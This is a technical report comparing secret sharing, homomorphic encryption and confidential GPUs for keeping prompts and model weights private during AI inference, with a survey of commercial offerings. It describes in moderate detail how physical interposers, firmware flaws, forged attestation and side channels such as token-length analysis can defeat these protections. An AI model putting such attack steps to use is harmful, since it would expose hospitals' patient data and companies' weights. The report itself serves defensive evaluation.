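These attacks do not work against secret sharing. A shuffled list still contains the model's real intermediate values, so an attacker can test a guess by computing the values it would produce and comparing them with the list. A server in PUMA cannot test guesses this way, because the two pieces it holds are equally consistent with every possible secret. SIGMA and FuseFSS reveal numbers during the computation, but they first add a fresh random mask, so those numbers are also consistent with every possible secret. The attacks do undermine the speed figures of systems that rely on shuffling.

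After breaking the shuffled designs, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues proposed *Cascade*, which divides the prompt's tokens among many machines so that each sees only scattered parts of the text. A pass through BERT-base took 0.74 seconds on 18 machines, compared with 34 seconds for PUMA. Thomas and colleagues claim only statistical security, meaning that the attacks they tried recovered little. The hospital would have to trust the machines' operators not to pool their parts. Some machines also read tokens of the prompt directly, and in the settings that resisted attack best, they read runs of eight, long enough to contain a patient's name.

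## What must users trust in a confidential GPU, and how has it failed?

With a confidential GPU, the hospital and the AI company no longer have to trust the cloud company's administrators, but they do have to trust the chip designers, the people who write and check the software, and anyone who can physically reach the server. A failure by any one of these parties can expose the prompt and the weights, whereas one dishonest operator in a three-server system learns nothing alone. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open the server can break the GPU's protection with less than $1,000 of equipment.

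### Who has to be honest

| Trusted party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| CPU designer (Intel or AMD) | It certifies a fake CPU, or a flaw in its firmware lets the operator into the virtual machine |
| GPU designer (Nvidia) | It certifies a fake GPU, or a flaw in its firmware opens the GPU's memory |
| Attestation service | It approves a machine that should fail the check |
| Key-release administrator | They send the key for the weights to the wrong machine |
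| Publisher of the software | The program logs prompts or has a bug that lets an intruder in |
| Anyone who can reach the hardware | They attach a device to the memory or swap a part |

The chip designers' signing keys matter most, because every attestation check depends on them. A thief with Intel's root key could certify an ordinary computer as a genuine TDX machine, and customers would have no way to tell. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) adds that a CPU's designer knows either its attestation key or the secret from which that key is derived. Customers must also trust Nvidia's closed firmware, and trust Nvidia to destroy its copies of each GPU's private key. Renting from clouds in several countries would not spread this risk, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

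The cloud company has a smaller role, but users must still trust it for availability because it can switch off the server or block the network, according to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*. The document also lists what confidential computing does not protect against: a malicious virtual machine image, bugs in the program that runs the model, a program that logs prompts, a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels, and physical attack.

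### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed a physical attack in *TEE.fail*. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between one of a server's removable main memory modules and its slot, and connected it to a device that records the signals passing through. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. One version fits into a 17-inch briefcase, and Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, says the attack takes three minutes.

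The recorder captures only encrypted data, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Suppose a program repeatedly writes a patient's test result to the same address. "Positive" might always appear on the wires as 7C41 and "negative" as 09E2. An observer who cannot decrypt either code can still see which results match, and learning one result reveals all the others.

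*Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2025) acknowledges this limit. Intel's CPUs encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and an observer can build a separate dictionary of codes for each block. The encryption therefore protects data from someone who sees the encrypted memory once, such as a thief who removes the memory modules, but not from someone who watches it change.

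Chuang and colleagues used such a dictionary to steal a machine's signing key, which Intel certifies and the machine uses to certify its attestation keys. When the CPU signs something, it processes a secret number in small chunks and fetches an entry from a short table for each chunk. The team learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, watched which ones the CPU fetched, and recovered the secret number from a single signature. With the stolen key, they could sign a TDX report about any software on any computer, even one without an Intel CPU. The machine they attacked had all of Intel's updates and the best attestation status Intel gives.

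The attacker needs control of the operating system as well as physical access. The recorder can watch only one of the 16 or more memory channels that a TDX server uses, so the team changed the operating system's kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel and to control the timing of the protected program. The server's operator could do this, but a visitor with only physical access could not. After obtaining the key, the operator can remove the recorder permanently.

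The team recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. AMD had recently added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the encrypted data on the memory wires. The team did not extract AMD's attestation key, which a separate security processor uses.

Intel's earlier design for PCs changed the ciphertext on every write, which would have made a dictionary useless, but the design protected only a few hundred megabytes. Doing the same for the terabyte of memory in a large server would take extra storage and slow the machine down. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing CPUs.

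A month earlier, researchers had published two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory. WireTap also recorded encrypted traffic to recover keys from SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE. Battering RAM interfered with the traffic. Its interposer made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker could reach protected data through an address they were allowed to use. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), CPUs' startup checks missed the interposer because it did this only after startup.

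### Borrowing someone else's GPU

None of these attacks accessed a GPU's memory, yet TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation. The customer's random number proves that an H100's report is new, but the report doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU. An attacker can therefore pass the random number to a genuine H100 somewhere else and send back its report.

Normally the software in the virtual machine prevents this by exchanging keys with the GPU it has checked and sending data only over that connection. The customer relies on the CPU's report to confirm that this software is running. An attacker who can forge that report may not be running a confidential virtual machine at all, and can use the borrowed GPU report to make the system look genuine.

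Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They ran two applications without any protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model. Both passed the checks for Intel and Nvidia hardware, using a report from a GPU the team did not own. A hospital relying on these checks would see two valid signatures and send its notes to an ordinary server.

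The AI company would be in more danger than the hospital, because its key service would send the key for the weights to the fake machine, whose owner could decrypt and copy the entire model.

### Why the chip makers will not fix it

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that such attacks are out of scope. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost of owning a server. Nvidia stated that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. This offers little reassurance, because the attack starts by forging TDX reports.

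In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also called Battering RAM's method out of scope. But in December 2025 it still released updates for a different flaw that required physical access, and described those updates in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace, whereas the memory encryption is built into the chip.

Programmers can protect small secrets by mixing in a number that changes with every write. The researchers suggest using half of each 16-byte block for a counter, which doubles the data's size. That is reasonable for a signing key, but a large model passing through main memory would need far more extra space. Intel warns that adding a random number only once does not help much, since it just makes the attacker's dictionary larger.

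The companies have been less careful in their marketing than in their technical documents. Goodin found that Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", which contradicts its own threat model. He named several other organisations that made confusing, misleading or false statements of this kind, and counted more than a dozen more.

### The cloud company has the keys to the building

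TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the host's software, and a cloud company has both. This is the most serious objection to confidential GPUs. They are meant to protect the hospital from the server's operator, but the chip makers assume that the operator keeps attackers away from the hardware. HD Moore, a security researcher whom Goodin interviewed, was surprised that the chip makers exclude physical access from their threat models "when it's the entire point".

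The TEE is still useful because one employee of a cloud company usually can't defeat it alone. An administrator who could otherwise read the hospital's notes from a desk must also get a device into a particular server, by entering a guarded building or recruiting someone who works there. Large cloud companies usually separate system administration from physical access to the servers and record who opens which rack. Few criminals who break in over the internet could get a device installed.

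The company's management could easily arrange the attack by ordering a technician to fit the device and an engineer to change the kernel. It could then use the stolen key to serve the hospital from an unprotected machine. Because the company controls the network, it could also choose which requests went to that machine. A government might compel the company to do this, though Goodin reports that it is unclear whether a valid subpoena could. The hospital is therefore well protected against a rogue employee but not against a cloud company that attacks its own customers.

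The hospital has the same problem when an AI company runs its own data centre, because the company promising not to read the notes also owns the building. The company's weights are much safer there, because it controls who can touch the machines.

An attacker without a data centre can also use this method by buying a suitable server, extracting its key at home and presenting the machine as part of a reputable cloud. The attacker would still have to persuade customers to connect to the machine or divert their traffic to it. Services that accept computers from strangers, as many blockchain networks do, are particularly vulnerable. After WireTap, one such network, Secret Network, restricted itself to a list of known machines and stopped accepting new ones.

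### Proving where the machine is

Ordinary attestation shows what software a machine has loaded but not where the machine is. Several schemes add a signed statement about who owns the machine. Most rely on a permanent identifier in each CPU, which also appears in the CPU's attestation evidence. The owner signs a certificate for that identifier, and the customer checks that it matches the one in the evidence. A key stolen from a server in a basement would fail this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier.

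*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different link, called Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines the CPU's report with one from a TPM, a separate component that records how a machine started. The cloud company vouches for the TPM, and matching measurements in the two reports show that they come from the same machine. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) sets out Intel's draft format for signed statements of ownership. Intel already offers software for creating and checking these statements. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does a similar job for several makes of CPU and adds about 5 milliseconds to the attestation check.

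| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD only; apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner, or someone acting for it | Intel only; no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a TPM | A TPM report takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds and brings its own security flaws |
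| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that owns machines | A prototype; customers must trust the owner's physical security |

The missing link between the GPU and the virtual machine needs a separate fix. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the CPU's report, so that a single Intel signature covers both. This stops an attacker from combining a genuine CPU report with a GPU report from elsewhere. But an attacker who has stolen the CPU's key can still forge a CPU report that contains a GPU report from elsewhere, so the customer also needs to check the CPU's identifier.

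With any of these schemes, the hospital learns who owns the building that houses the server, but it must still trust that owner. Sakurai explicitly assumes that no attacker can reach the listed machines, and makes the owner responsible for keeping attackers out.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Software flaws break the promise that the chip makers do make, because the attacker needs only the control of the host that a cloud administrator already has. Researchers have found such flaws in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, and these examples are from AMD's:

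| Attack | Published | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp | 2023 | Return parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state |
| Heckler | 2024 | Disrupt the virtual machine's software by sending it false interrupts |
| EntrySign | 2025 | Load altered microcode, the CPU's lowest-level software |
| RMPocalypse | 2025 | Tamper with the table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory |
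| Fabricked | 2026 | Read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports |

Fabricked is the most alarming of these attacks for a hospital because an operator could have used it to read prompts without physical access to the machine. It misdirects memory traffic inside the CPU while the machine starts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it worked every time and required no code inside the victim's virtual machine.

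Shen and Qin note that AMD has released updates for flaws in its firmware and microcode. Customers can check the version number in an attestation report and refuse machines that lack these updates. This protects them only if operators cannot fake the version number.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a stolen key wouldn't expose the keys for newer firmware. Each chip has a secret seed, which it hashes many times to produce the key for its current firmware, with fewer hashes for newer versions. Hashing works in only one direction, so an attacker with the key for version 10 can calculate the key for version 9 but not for version 11. An attacker with the seed can calculate all of them.

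Shen and Qin extracted that seed from an AMD EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. They used a flaw in the chip's permanent startup code, which AMD had announced in 2021 without technical details, to run their own firmware on the security processor. An operator who repeated this could load old, vulnerable firmware and sign reports showing the newest version. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so later generations may not have the same weakness.

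AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on an older flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the hashing scheme was meant to keep new reports reliable even after someone had broken into old firmware.

### Watching from next door

In a side-channel attack, the operator infers secrets without reading them directly, from which parts of memory a program uses, how long it takes or how its encrypted data changes. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a 2026 tool of the same name that traces a TDX virtual machine's memory accesses down to a single 64-byte cache line. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD discusses attacks that use a CPU's controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers both kinds of attack out of scope and tells programmers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets.

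In a language model service, the virtual machine normally turns the hospital's notes into token numbers by looking up pieces of text in a table, and the words determine which entries it reads. An operator who could follow those lookups closely enough might reconstruct the prompt. The service could read the table in a fixed pattern instead, but that would be slower.

Other researchers have attacked the model's own computation. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts weights from changes in encrypted memory. A later attack, CipherSteal, recovers a neural network's inputs. Both target models that run inside a CPU's TEE. A confidential GPU does the large matrix calculations in memory that the operator's software cannot read even in encrypted form, so the CPU leaks less.

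There is less evidence about side channels on the GPU itself. The timing leaks that Gu and colleagues found did not expose a prompt or a weight. In confidential mode, one virtual machine has the whole GPU, so no other customer can attack it from the same chip, as happens in many side-channel attacks on shared processors. But Nvidia does not promise to stop side channels, and outsiders can't inspect much of the design.

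In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in the rows next to them. In 2025, a University of Toronto team did this on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. Flipping a single well-chosen bit in an image model's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. In 2026, researchers used flipped bits on GDDR6 cards to access other programs' memory.

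According to the 2026 reports, Rowhammer is unlikely to work on H100-class memory. The H100 uses HBM3, which has built-in error correction that can repair single flipped bits. The attacker would also have to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is difficult when one virtual machine has the GPU to itself. For the hospital, Rowhammer is a much smaller worry than a flaw like Fabricked.

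### Guessing an encrypted answer from its size

Chat services usually send an answer a few tokens at a time so the user can start reading immediately. TLS hides the contents of each message but not its length. If a service sends every token separately, an observer might see messages of 3, 8, 4 and 10 characters. Those lengths fit "The patient has pneumonia", counting the space before each word after the first, and rule out most other sentences.

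In 2024, Weiss and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University built an attack by training a language model to guess text from sequences of token lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an AI assistant's answers and identified the topic of 55%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers published Whisper Leak, an attack that uses message sizes and timing to detect whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. It works even when a service groups several tokens into each message. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random padding to their messages.

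A confidential GPU does not prevent this. The cloud company carries the encrypted messages from the virtual machine to the hospital, so it sees their sizes and times. Some services also use a small model to predict several tokens ahead. Predictable passages then arrive faster, which reveals a little more. The hospital can ask for the whole answer in one padded message, but the doctor then waits longer before seeing anything.

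Secret-shared serving leaks less about the words, because the servers can return each token as random pieces of a fixed size. An observer can still count the tokens and time the requests.

### What can a customer do after a key leaks?

A report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one, so customers may not find out about the theft for months. If Intel or Nvidia learns of the theft, it can revoke the key's certificate, and customers who check the revocation list will then reject the machine.

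*Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* also describes Intel's procedure for replacing vulnerable components. Operators install the new versions, and customers use attestation to check that they have. The machines also get new attestation keys, so customers who require the new version no longer accept the old keys. This works for a firmware flaw but not for TEE.fail, because the updated machine still has the same memory encryption and an attacker with physical access could steal the new key in the same way.

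Customers have found it hard to learn how to recover from such a theft. Elod asked on Intel's support forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, how to restore a machine, how long it takes and when customers' checks would begin to reject the old key. Elod also worried that a previous owner of a second-hand CPU could have taken its key years before selling it. As of November 2025, the question had no replies.

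The AI company can act without waiting for Intel by removing the machine's identifier from the list that its key service accepts. The service then immediately stops sending keys to anything that identifies itself as that machine. The hospital can block the identifier in its own software. An organisation that uses TEE Anchor can publish its own list of revoked machines, which Sakurai expects to be faster than reporting the theft to the chip maker and waiting.

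Intel's ownership endorsements take longer to withdraw. They last five years by default, and the draft has no way to cancel one early. If a cloud company sold a server after two years, its endorsement could remain valid for another three. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods and a factory reset when the owner changes. The reset gives the machine a new identifier that the old endorsement does not cover. But a thief who had copied the old key could presumably keep using it with the old identifier until Intel revoked the certificate.

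Extracting a Milan chip's seed is worse, because the seed is fixed in the chip and produces the keys for every future firmware version. No update can make that chip trustworthy again, so a cautious customer would refuse it, or refuse Milan altogether.

Revocation protects only later requests. The hospital loses only the notes it sent to a fake machine, but the AI company can lose its whole model the first time its key service accepts a forged report.

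## Which approach do companies use to protect prompts?

The large companies that offer to hide prompts from their own staff while a model processes them all use trusted hardware. Apple, Google and Meta have such systems in production, Cohere sells one to businesses, and OpenAI began testing one with a few customers in November 2026. Searches of company pages and news up to 5 December 2026 found no large provider that processes prompts with three-party computation.

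Some companies use trusted hardware other than confidential GPUs. Apple and Google run their services on chips they designed themselves, and AWS's Nitro Enclaves have no GPU. In the table, "production" means the system is open to ordinary customers, "pilot" means it is open only to customers the company has chosen, and "research preview" means it is for experiments with test data.

| System | Status | What isolates the prompt | What outsiders can check |
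|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In production since October 2024 | Apple's own server chips | Software releases, against a public log |
| Meta Private Processing | In production since June 2025 | AMD CPUs and Nvidia confidential GPUs | Software fingerprints in an outside log; audits |
| Google Private AI Compute | In production since November 2025 | AMD CPUs and Google's own AI chips | An outside audit |
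| Azure confidential GPU machines | In production since September 2024 | AMD CPUs and Nvidia H100s | Attestation of CPU and GPU |
| Google Cloud confidential GPU machines | In production | Intel CPUs and Nvidia H100s | Attestation of CPU and GPU |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | In production since 2020 | AWS's Nitro hardware, CPU only | Attestation of the enclave's program |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Launched September 2026, though Cohere's FAQ calls it a beta | Intel or AMD CPUs and Nvidia H100s | Attestation; open-source components |
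| OpenAI Private Inference | Pilot since 25 November 2026 | Confidential computing, chips undisclosed | Attestation promised, details undisclosed |
| Belfort Bel-0 | Research preview since 30 November 2026 | Homomorphic encryption | No attestation; the user holds the only key |

### Apple, Google and Meta

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 and put it into service that October. An iPhone runs small models itself and sends harder requests to Apple's servers. Before sending a request, the phone collects attestations from a group of servers and checks that their software is listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. The servers have no remote login for engineers, and they delete each request after answering it.

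Apple also tried to prevent a company insider from picking out one person's requests and sending them to a compromised server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address, so Apple cannot tell whose request it is routing. Apple and the relay company could work out who sent a request if they colluded, so the design depends on a limited version of the non-collusion assumption in three-party computation. Their collusion would not reveal the request's text, because the relay never has a key to it.

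Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors part of the process. These checks are meant to guard against someone adding a device during manufacture or delivery. Most cloud companies promise less, although customers can't inspect Apple's servers.

Researchers can download Apple's server software and run it in a virtual machine on a Mac. Apple has published source code for some of the security components. For the rest of the software, researchers have to work from compiled programs, which takes much longer. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks.

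Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs its Gemini models on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for its data centres. It was first used for features on Pixel phones, including summaries of voice recordings. The phone opens an encrypted connection to an attested server with an AMD processor, and that server passes the request to other attested machines. Google also uses outside relays to hide users' IP addresses.

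The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's design before the launch. It found a timing leak in the relay that might identify users in some circumstances, and rated the risk low. It concluded that users are well protected from outsiders and rogue employees, unless Google as an organisation decides to read their data. Google designs the TPUs, writes the software and runs the data centres, so, as with Apple, no independent company vouches for any of them.

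WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the phones in a conversation can read them. If an ordinary server summarized unread messages, it would have to see their text, and WhatsApp could no longer say that it can't read them. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to address this, and launched optional message summaries in the United States that June. The summaries run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, so of the three systems, Meta's is the closest to what a hospital could rent.

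Meta records the fingerprints of its server software in a log that another company keeps, so it cannot secretly run different software for one user. Trail of Bits, one of the outside auditors Meta hired, found several serious flaws, which Meta fixed. In one case, the virtual machine read some of its settings after the hardware had measured it. An insider could have used those settings, which attestation did not cover, to load extra code without changing the fingerprint.

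*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also describes all three systems as in production. It warns that they don't offer the true guarantees that end-to-end encryption does, because users still have to trust the hardware makers and the companies that run the relays, among others.

### Renting a confidential GPU

An organisation that wants to choose its own model can rent a confidential machine. Microsoft's Azure made virtual machines with an AMD processor and one H100 generally available in September 2024. Google Cloud pairs the H100 with Intel's TDX, the combination that Wang, Waqas and Smith tested for Mozilla's Anonym.

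Whoever rents one of these machines must supply the software to run on it. If the hospital rents one and loads an open model, the cloud company can't read its notes, and no AI company is involved. The hospital can write the serving software itself or choose a program it has examined. But if an AI company rents the machine and sells access to it, the hospital is protected only if that company lets it check the attestation and the code. The hospital therefore can't learn much about who can read its notes from a vendor's claim that it uses confidential GPUs. Microsoft has also previewed a ready-made confidential GPU service for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model.

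AWS instead uses its own isolation system, Nitro. A Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine that even the administrator of the surrounding rented machine cannot enter. It gets its own share of the processor and memory but no disk, direct network connection or GPU, so it suits small models better than large ones. AWS has since extended attestation to whole rented machines, including ones with GPUs. On these machines, AWS's Nitro chips and hypervisor provide the isolation, whereas Nvidia's confidential mode is meant to keep the hypervisor out. AWS says that its staff have no way to log in to the underlying servers, and NCC Group agreed after reviewing the design in 2023. Customers must still trust AWS, because it both designs the isolation and runs the servers.

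Several smaller companies sell complete services on confidential hardware. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Phala's models beside those of Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, Fortanix and others, and checks their attestations in a single format. The measurable traffic is small. As of 11 November 2026, Phala handled about 648,000 tokens a day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. The confidential H100 in the Anonym test could generate that many in about nine minutes. Phala's total traffic is larger because it also has customers who connect directly.

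Open-source versions are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* announced a collaboration with the Tinfoil community to explore a complete system for private prompts and proprietary models.

### Cohere's encrypted vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells mainly to businesses, offers a service much closer to what the hospital needs. Its Model Vault gives each customer a dedicated deployment that Cohere manages. Cohere introduced the standard version in January (Cohere, 2026) and the encrypted version on 16 September, according to the VentureBeat article *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

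A small program called a proxy runs on the hospital's side. It sends notes only after the vault has passed attestation, and encrypts them with a key that Cohere never receives.

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the hospital's own proxy checks the hardware's evidence from AMD machines, but Intel's online service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the evidence from Intel machines. An AMD deployment therefore involves one fewer outside service, while an Intel deployment relies on Intel to assess its own processors.

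The choice of models is limited. Every model in Cohere's *Supported models* runs on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. With nothing else in memory, that is enough for 80 billion weights at 8 bits each, or 160 billion at 4 bits, so the 397-billion-weight model Nvidia used in its speed tests would not fit. Most of Cohere's own models on the list search, sort or transcribe documents, and the only standard one that generates text is for code. For a summary, the hospital would probably choose one of the open models, which include Gemma, GPT-OSS, Phi and Qwen. The service runs only in the United States so far, with the European Union and Canada to follow.

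Cohere's descriptions of the service are not fully consistent. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs model serving at Cohere, told Kerner that encryption costs nothing extra, but Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes the product as a beta with separate pricing. The FAQ is undated, so one of the two may be out of date. Kerner also reports that Cohere plans to make the full serving software open source, but Cohere's security documentation already lists the vault's software containers as open source. A customer should ask for the exact code identified by the fingerprint it will check.

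Govindassamy also said that data is decrypted only where the processor must work on it. This overstates the protection on an H100, which keeps prompts and weights unencrypted in its own memory behind access controls. Cohere's documentation is more precise, describing the CPU's memory as encrypted and the GPU as running in confidential mode. The remaining risks it lists include attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the inside of a chip. TEE.fail needed much less physical access, since it only involved putting a cheap circuit board under a memory module.

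According to Govindassamy, a report accompanies every answer, which gives the hospital another useful assurance. Kerner found it unclear whether the hardware is checked for each request or only when the machine starts. A check made only at startup would miss any later compromise of the machine.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced Private Inference on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a small group of customers had started testing it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as running prompts in "attested confidential environments", where even OpenAI's engineers should be unable to read them. The product page lists it as an alpha, an early test version, and companies can register through a form.

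OpenAI has chosen hardware isolation but has not said which hardware. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) noted after the announcement that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the customers taking part, the launch date or the price. Nvidia's confidential GPUs are the obvious guess because OpenAI already uses Nvidia chips on a huge scale, but it has also ordered GPUs from AMD and worked with Broadcom on its own chip. It is also unclear whether outsiders will be able to read the software behind the attestation, which a hospital would need to do to rule out logging.

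Capacity seems to be limiting the rollout. Shekar, who leads the project at OpenAI, said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity so that it could expand. A GPU server can be used for this only if its processor, firmware and drivers all support confidential mode.

OpenAI may want to extend this protection well beyond business customers. According to its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, the team uses TEEs and end-to-end encryption to build features for ChatGPT, the API (the interface for other companies' software) and future consumer devices. The advertisement is good evidence that OpenAI is working on these features, but weak evidence that it has finished any of them. For now, a doctor who pastes notes into a personal ChatGPT account gets none of this protection. Faisal adds that OpenAI uses such conversations for training unless the user opts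 out.

### A promise to delete is something else

Many AI companies offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and answers after the request is finished. OpenAI renewed its promise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). It does not store eligible API customers' prompts and answers or make them available for staff to review, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and legally required reports.

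Zero data retention is a company's promise not to keep a prompt after answering it, while a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the prompt during the computation. If a hospital sends notes to an ordinary server with zero data retention, someone with access to the server's memory could still copy the notes while the model processes them. The hospital also has no technical way to confirm that the company deleted them.

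Deletion is still useful with hardware isolation, because a program inside a TEE could encrypt the hospital's notes and save them for years. Deletion also limits what a court can make a company hand over. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times obtained an order for 20 million user conversations, as the LessWrong essay recounts. Cohere's *Model Vault* makes zero data retention the default for both versions of its service, and only the encrypted version adds hardware isolation.

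Buyers could also mistake customer-held keys for private inference. In September 2026 Anthropic announced EFS, which stores a business's data in the business's own cloud account under its own keys. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026) presents EFS and Private Inference as part of the same shift from promises to technical controls. But the keys protect only the stored copy. Claude must receive readable text to answer, so EFS alone doesn't prevent access to the server's memory during the computation.

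These differences have started to affect what companies buy. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its data retention policy, and that Nvidia moved sensitive work to its own models. A deletion promise, hardware isolation or running a model themselves could have satisfied such customers, so their decisions are evidence of demand for privacy rather than for confidential GPUs in particular.

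### What secret-sharing companies sell

Several companies make money from secure multi-party computation, mostly for calculations much smaller than a language model's. Fireblocks uses it to protect cryptocurrency. Several machines hold pieces of a wallet's signing key and produce a signature together, so a thief who breaks into one machine can't spend the money. Each transaction needs one signature, and customers can easily wait a second for it.

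Cybernetica, an Estonian company, sells Sharemind, a system for joint statistics. In 2015 researchers used it to link about 10 million tax records with education records, to find out whether students who took jobs were more likely to drop out. Two government agencies and Cybernetica ran one server each. This arrangement met the non-collusion requirement about as well as any real deployment has, and the researchers didn't need the result immediately. Cybernetica also sells a version of Sharemind that runs on Intel's SGX, a TEE, instead of three servers.

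Ant Group, whose researchers built PUMA, the best-known three-party language model, has not made that method its main product for large models. When it introduced a commercial platform for protecting hosted large models in 2024, it described a combination of software and trusted hardware. Its SecretFlow framework supports both secret sharing and TEEs, and anyone with three servers can install it and try a small model.

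Nillion also uses trusted hardware to protect prompts. It began as a network for computing on data split among many independent machines, and its database product still stores data as secret shares, but its language model service, nilAI, runs open models inside TEEs.

Cape Privacy originally developed Moose, an open-source framework for machine learning with three-server replicated secret sharing, a technology very close to PUMA's. Although it had this three-party software, the company later built its commercial service on AWS Nitro Enclaves. In 2023 it offered CapeChat, a chat product that removed personal details from prompts before passing them to OpenAI's models.

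Based on publicly available information, companies sell secret sharing for keys, statistics and storage, and those that also serve large language models to customers use TEEs for that. A bank or government agency could be running a secret-shared model privately, and a small company could have a pilot it hasn't advertised.

### Bel-0

The cryptographic system closest to a usable service is Bel-0, which the Belgian-American start-up Belfort released on 30 November 2026. It answers encrypted prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024 with 8 billion weights. Bel-0 uses homomorphic encryption and does not need three servers. The user's device holds the only key to the answer.

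De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Belfort says this is more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. A 200-token summary would take under two minutes. PUMA took 164 seconds to produce its second token with a model of nearly the same size, so Bel-0 is about 330 times as fast, though on far more powerful hardware.

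Bel-0 still needs a great deal of GPU time. It generates two tokens per second on eight GPUs, which is four GPU-seconds per token, or more than an hour of GPU time for 1,000 tokens. The confidential H100 in the Anonym test took 0.8 seconds for 1,000 tokens, about one five-thousandth as much, even though the H100 is an older and slower chip. This comparison assumes that Bel-0 handles one request at a time, and the gap is smaller if it can process several together.

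Belfort says to use the preview only with test data, so the hospital could not give it real notes yet. Belfort recommends the current version for summarizing and classifying documents rather than for live conversation. The announcement also doesn't give the prompt length for the five-second figure. This matters for a hospital with long notes because the model must process the whole prompt before it starts to answer.

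Bel-0 protects prompts sent to a model that anyone can download. In most homomorphic systems, the server multiplies the encrypted prompt by unencrypted weights, so an AI company that ran a secret model on rented servers would still expose it to the cloud company. Encryption also does not prove that the server ran the advertised model. A dishonest operator could run a cheaper one and return an encrypted answer that looks just as valid.

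Belfort plans a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027, followed by special hardware. It aims to make encrypted AI cheaper by 2029 than running a model in-house. That is easier than undercutting the price of a confidential GPU, because a company that buys its own servers usually leaves them idle for much of the day.

Homomorphic encryption is already in everyday use for smaller jobs. Since 2024, iPhones have used it to look up unknown callers and match landmarks in photos without revealing the number or the picture to Apple's servers. For its language models, Apple instead built Private Cloud Compute that same year.

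## Which approach do companies use to protect model weights?

Companies that place secret weights on machines they don't control rely on trusted hardware, usually Nvidia's confidential GPUs. In most of the named examples, the models are installed at customers' sites. Anthropic and OpenAI have published designs and goals for their main services, but not descriptions of a working system, and some of the chips they use have no confidential mode.

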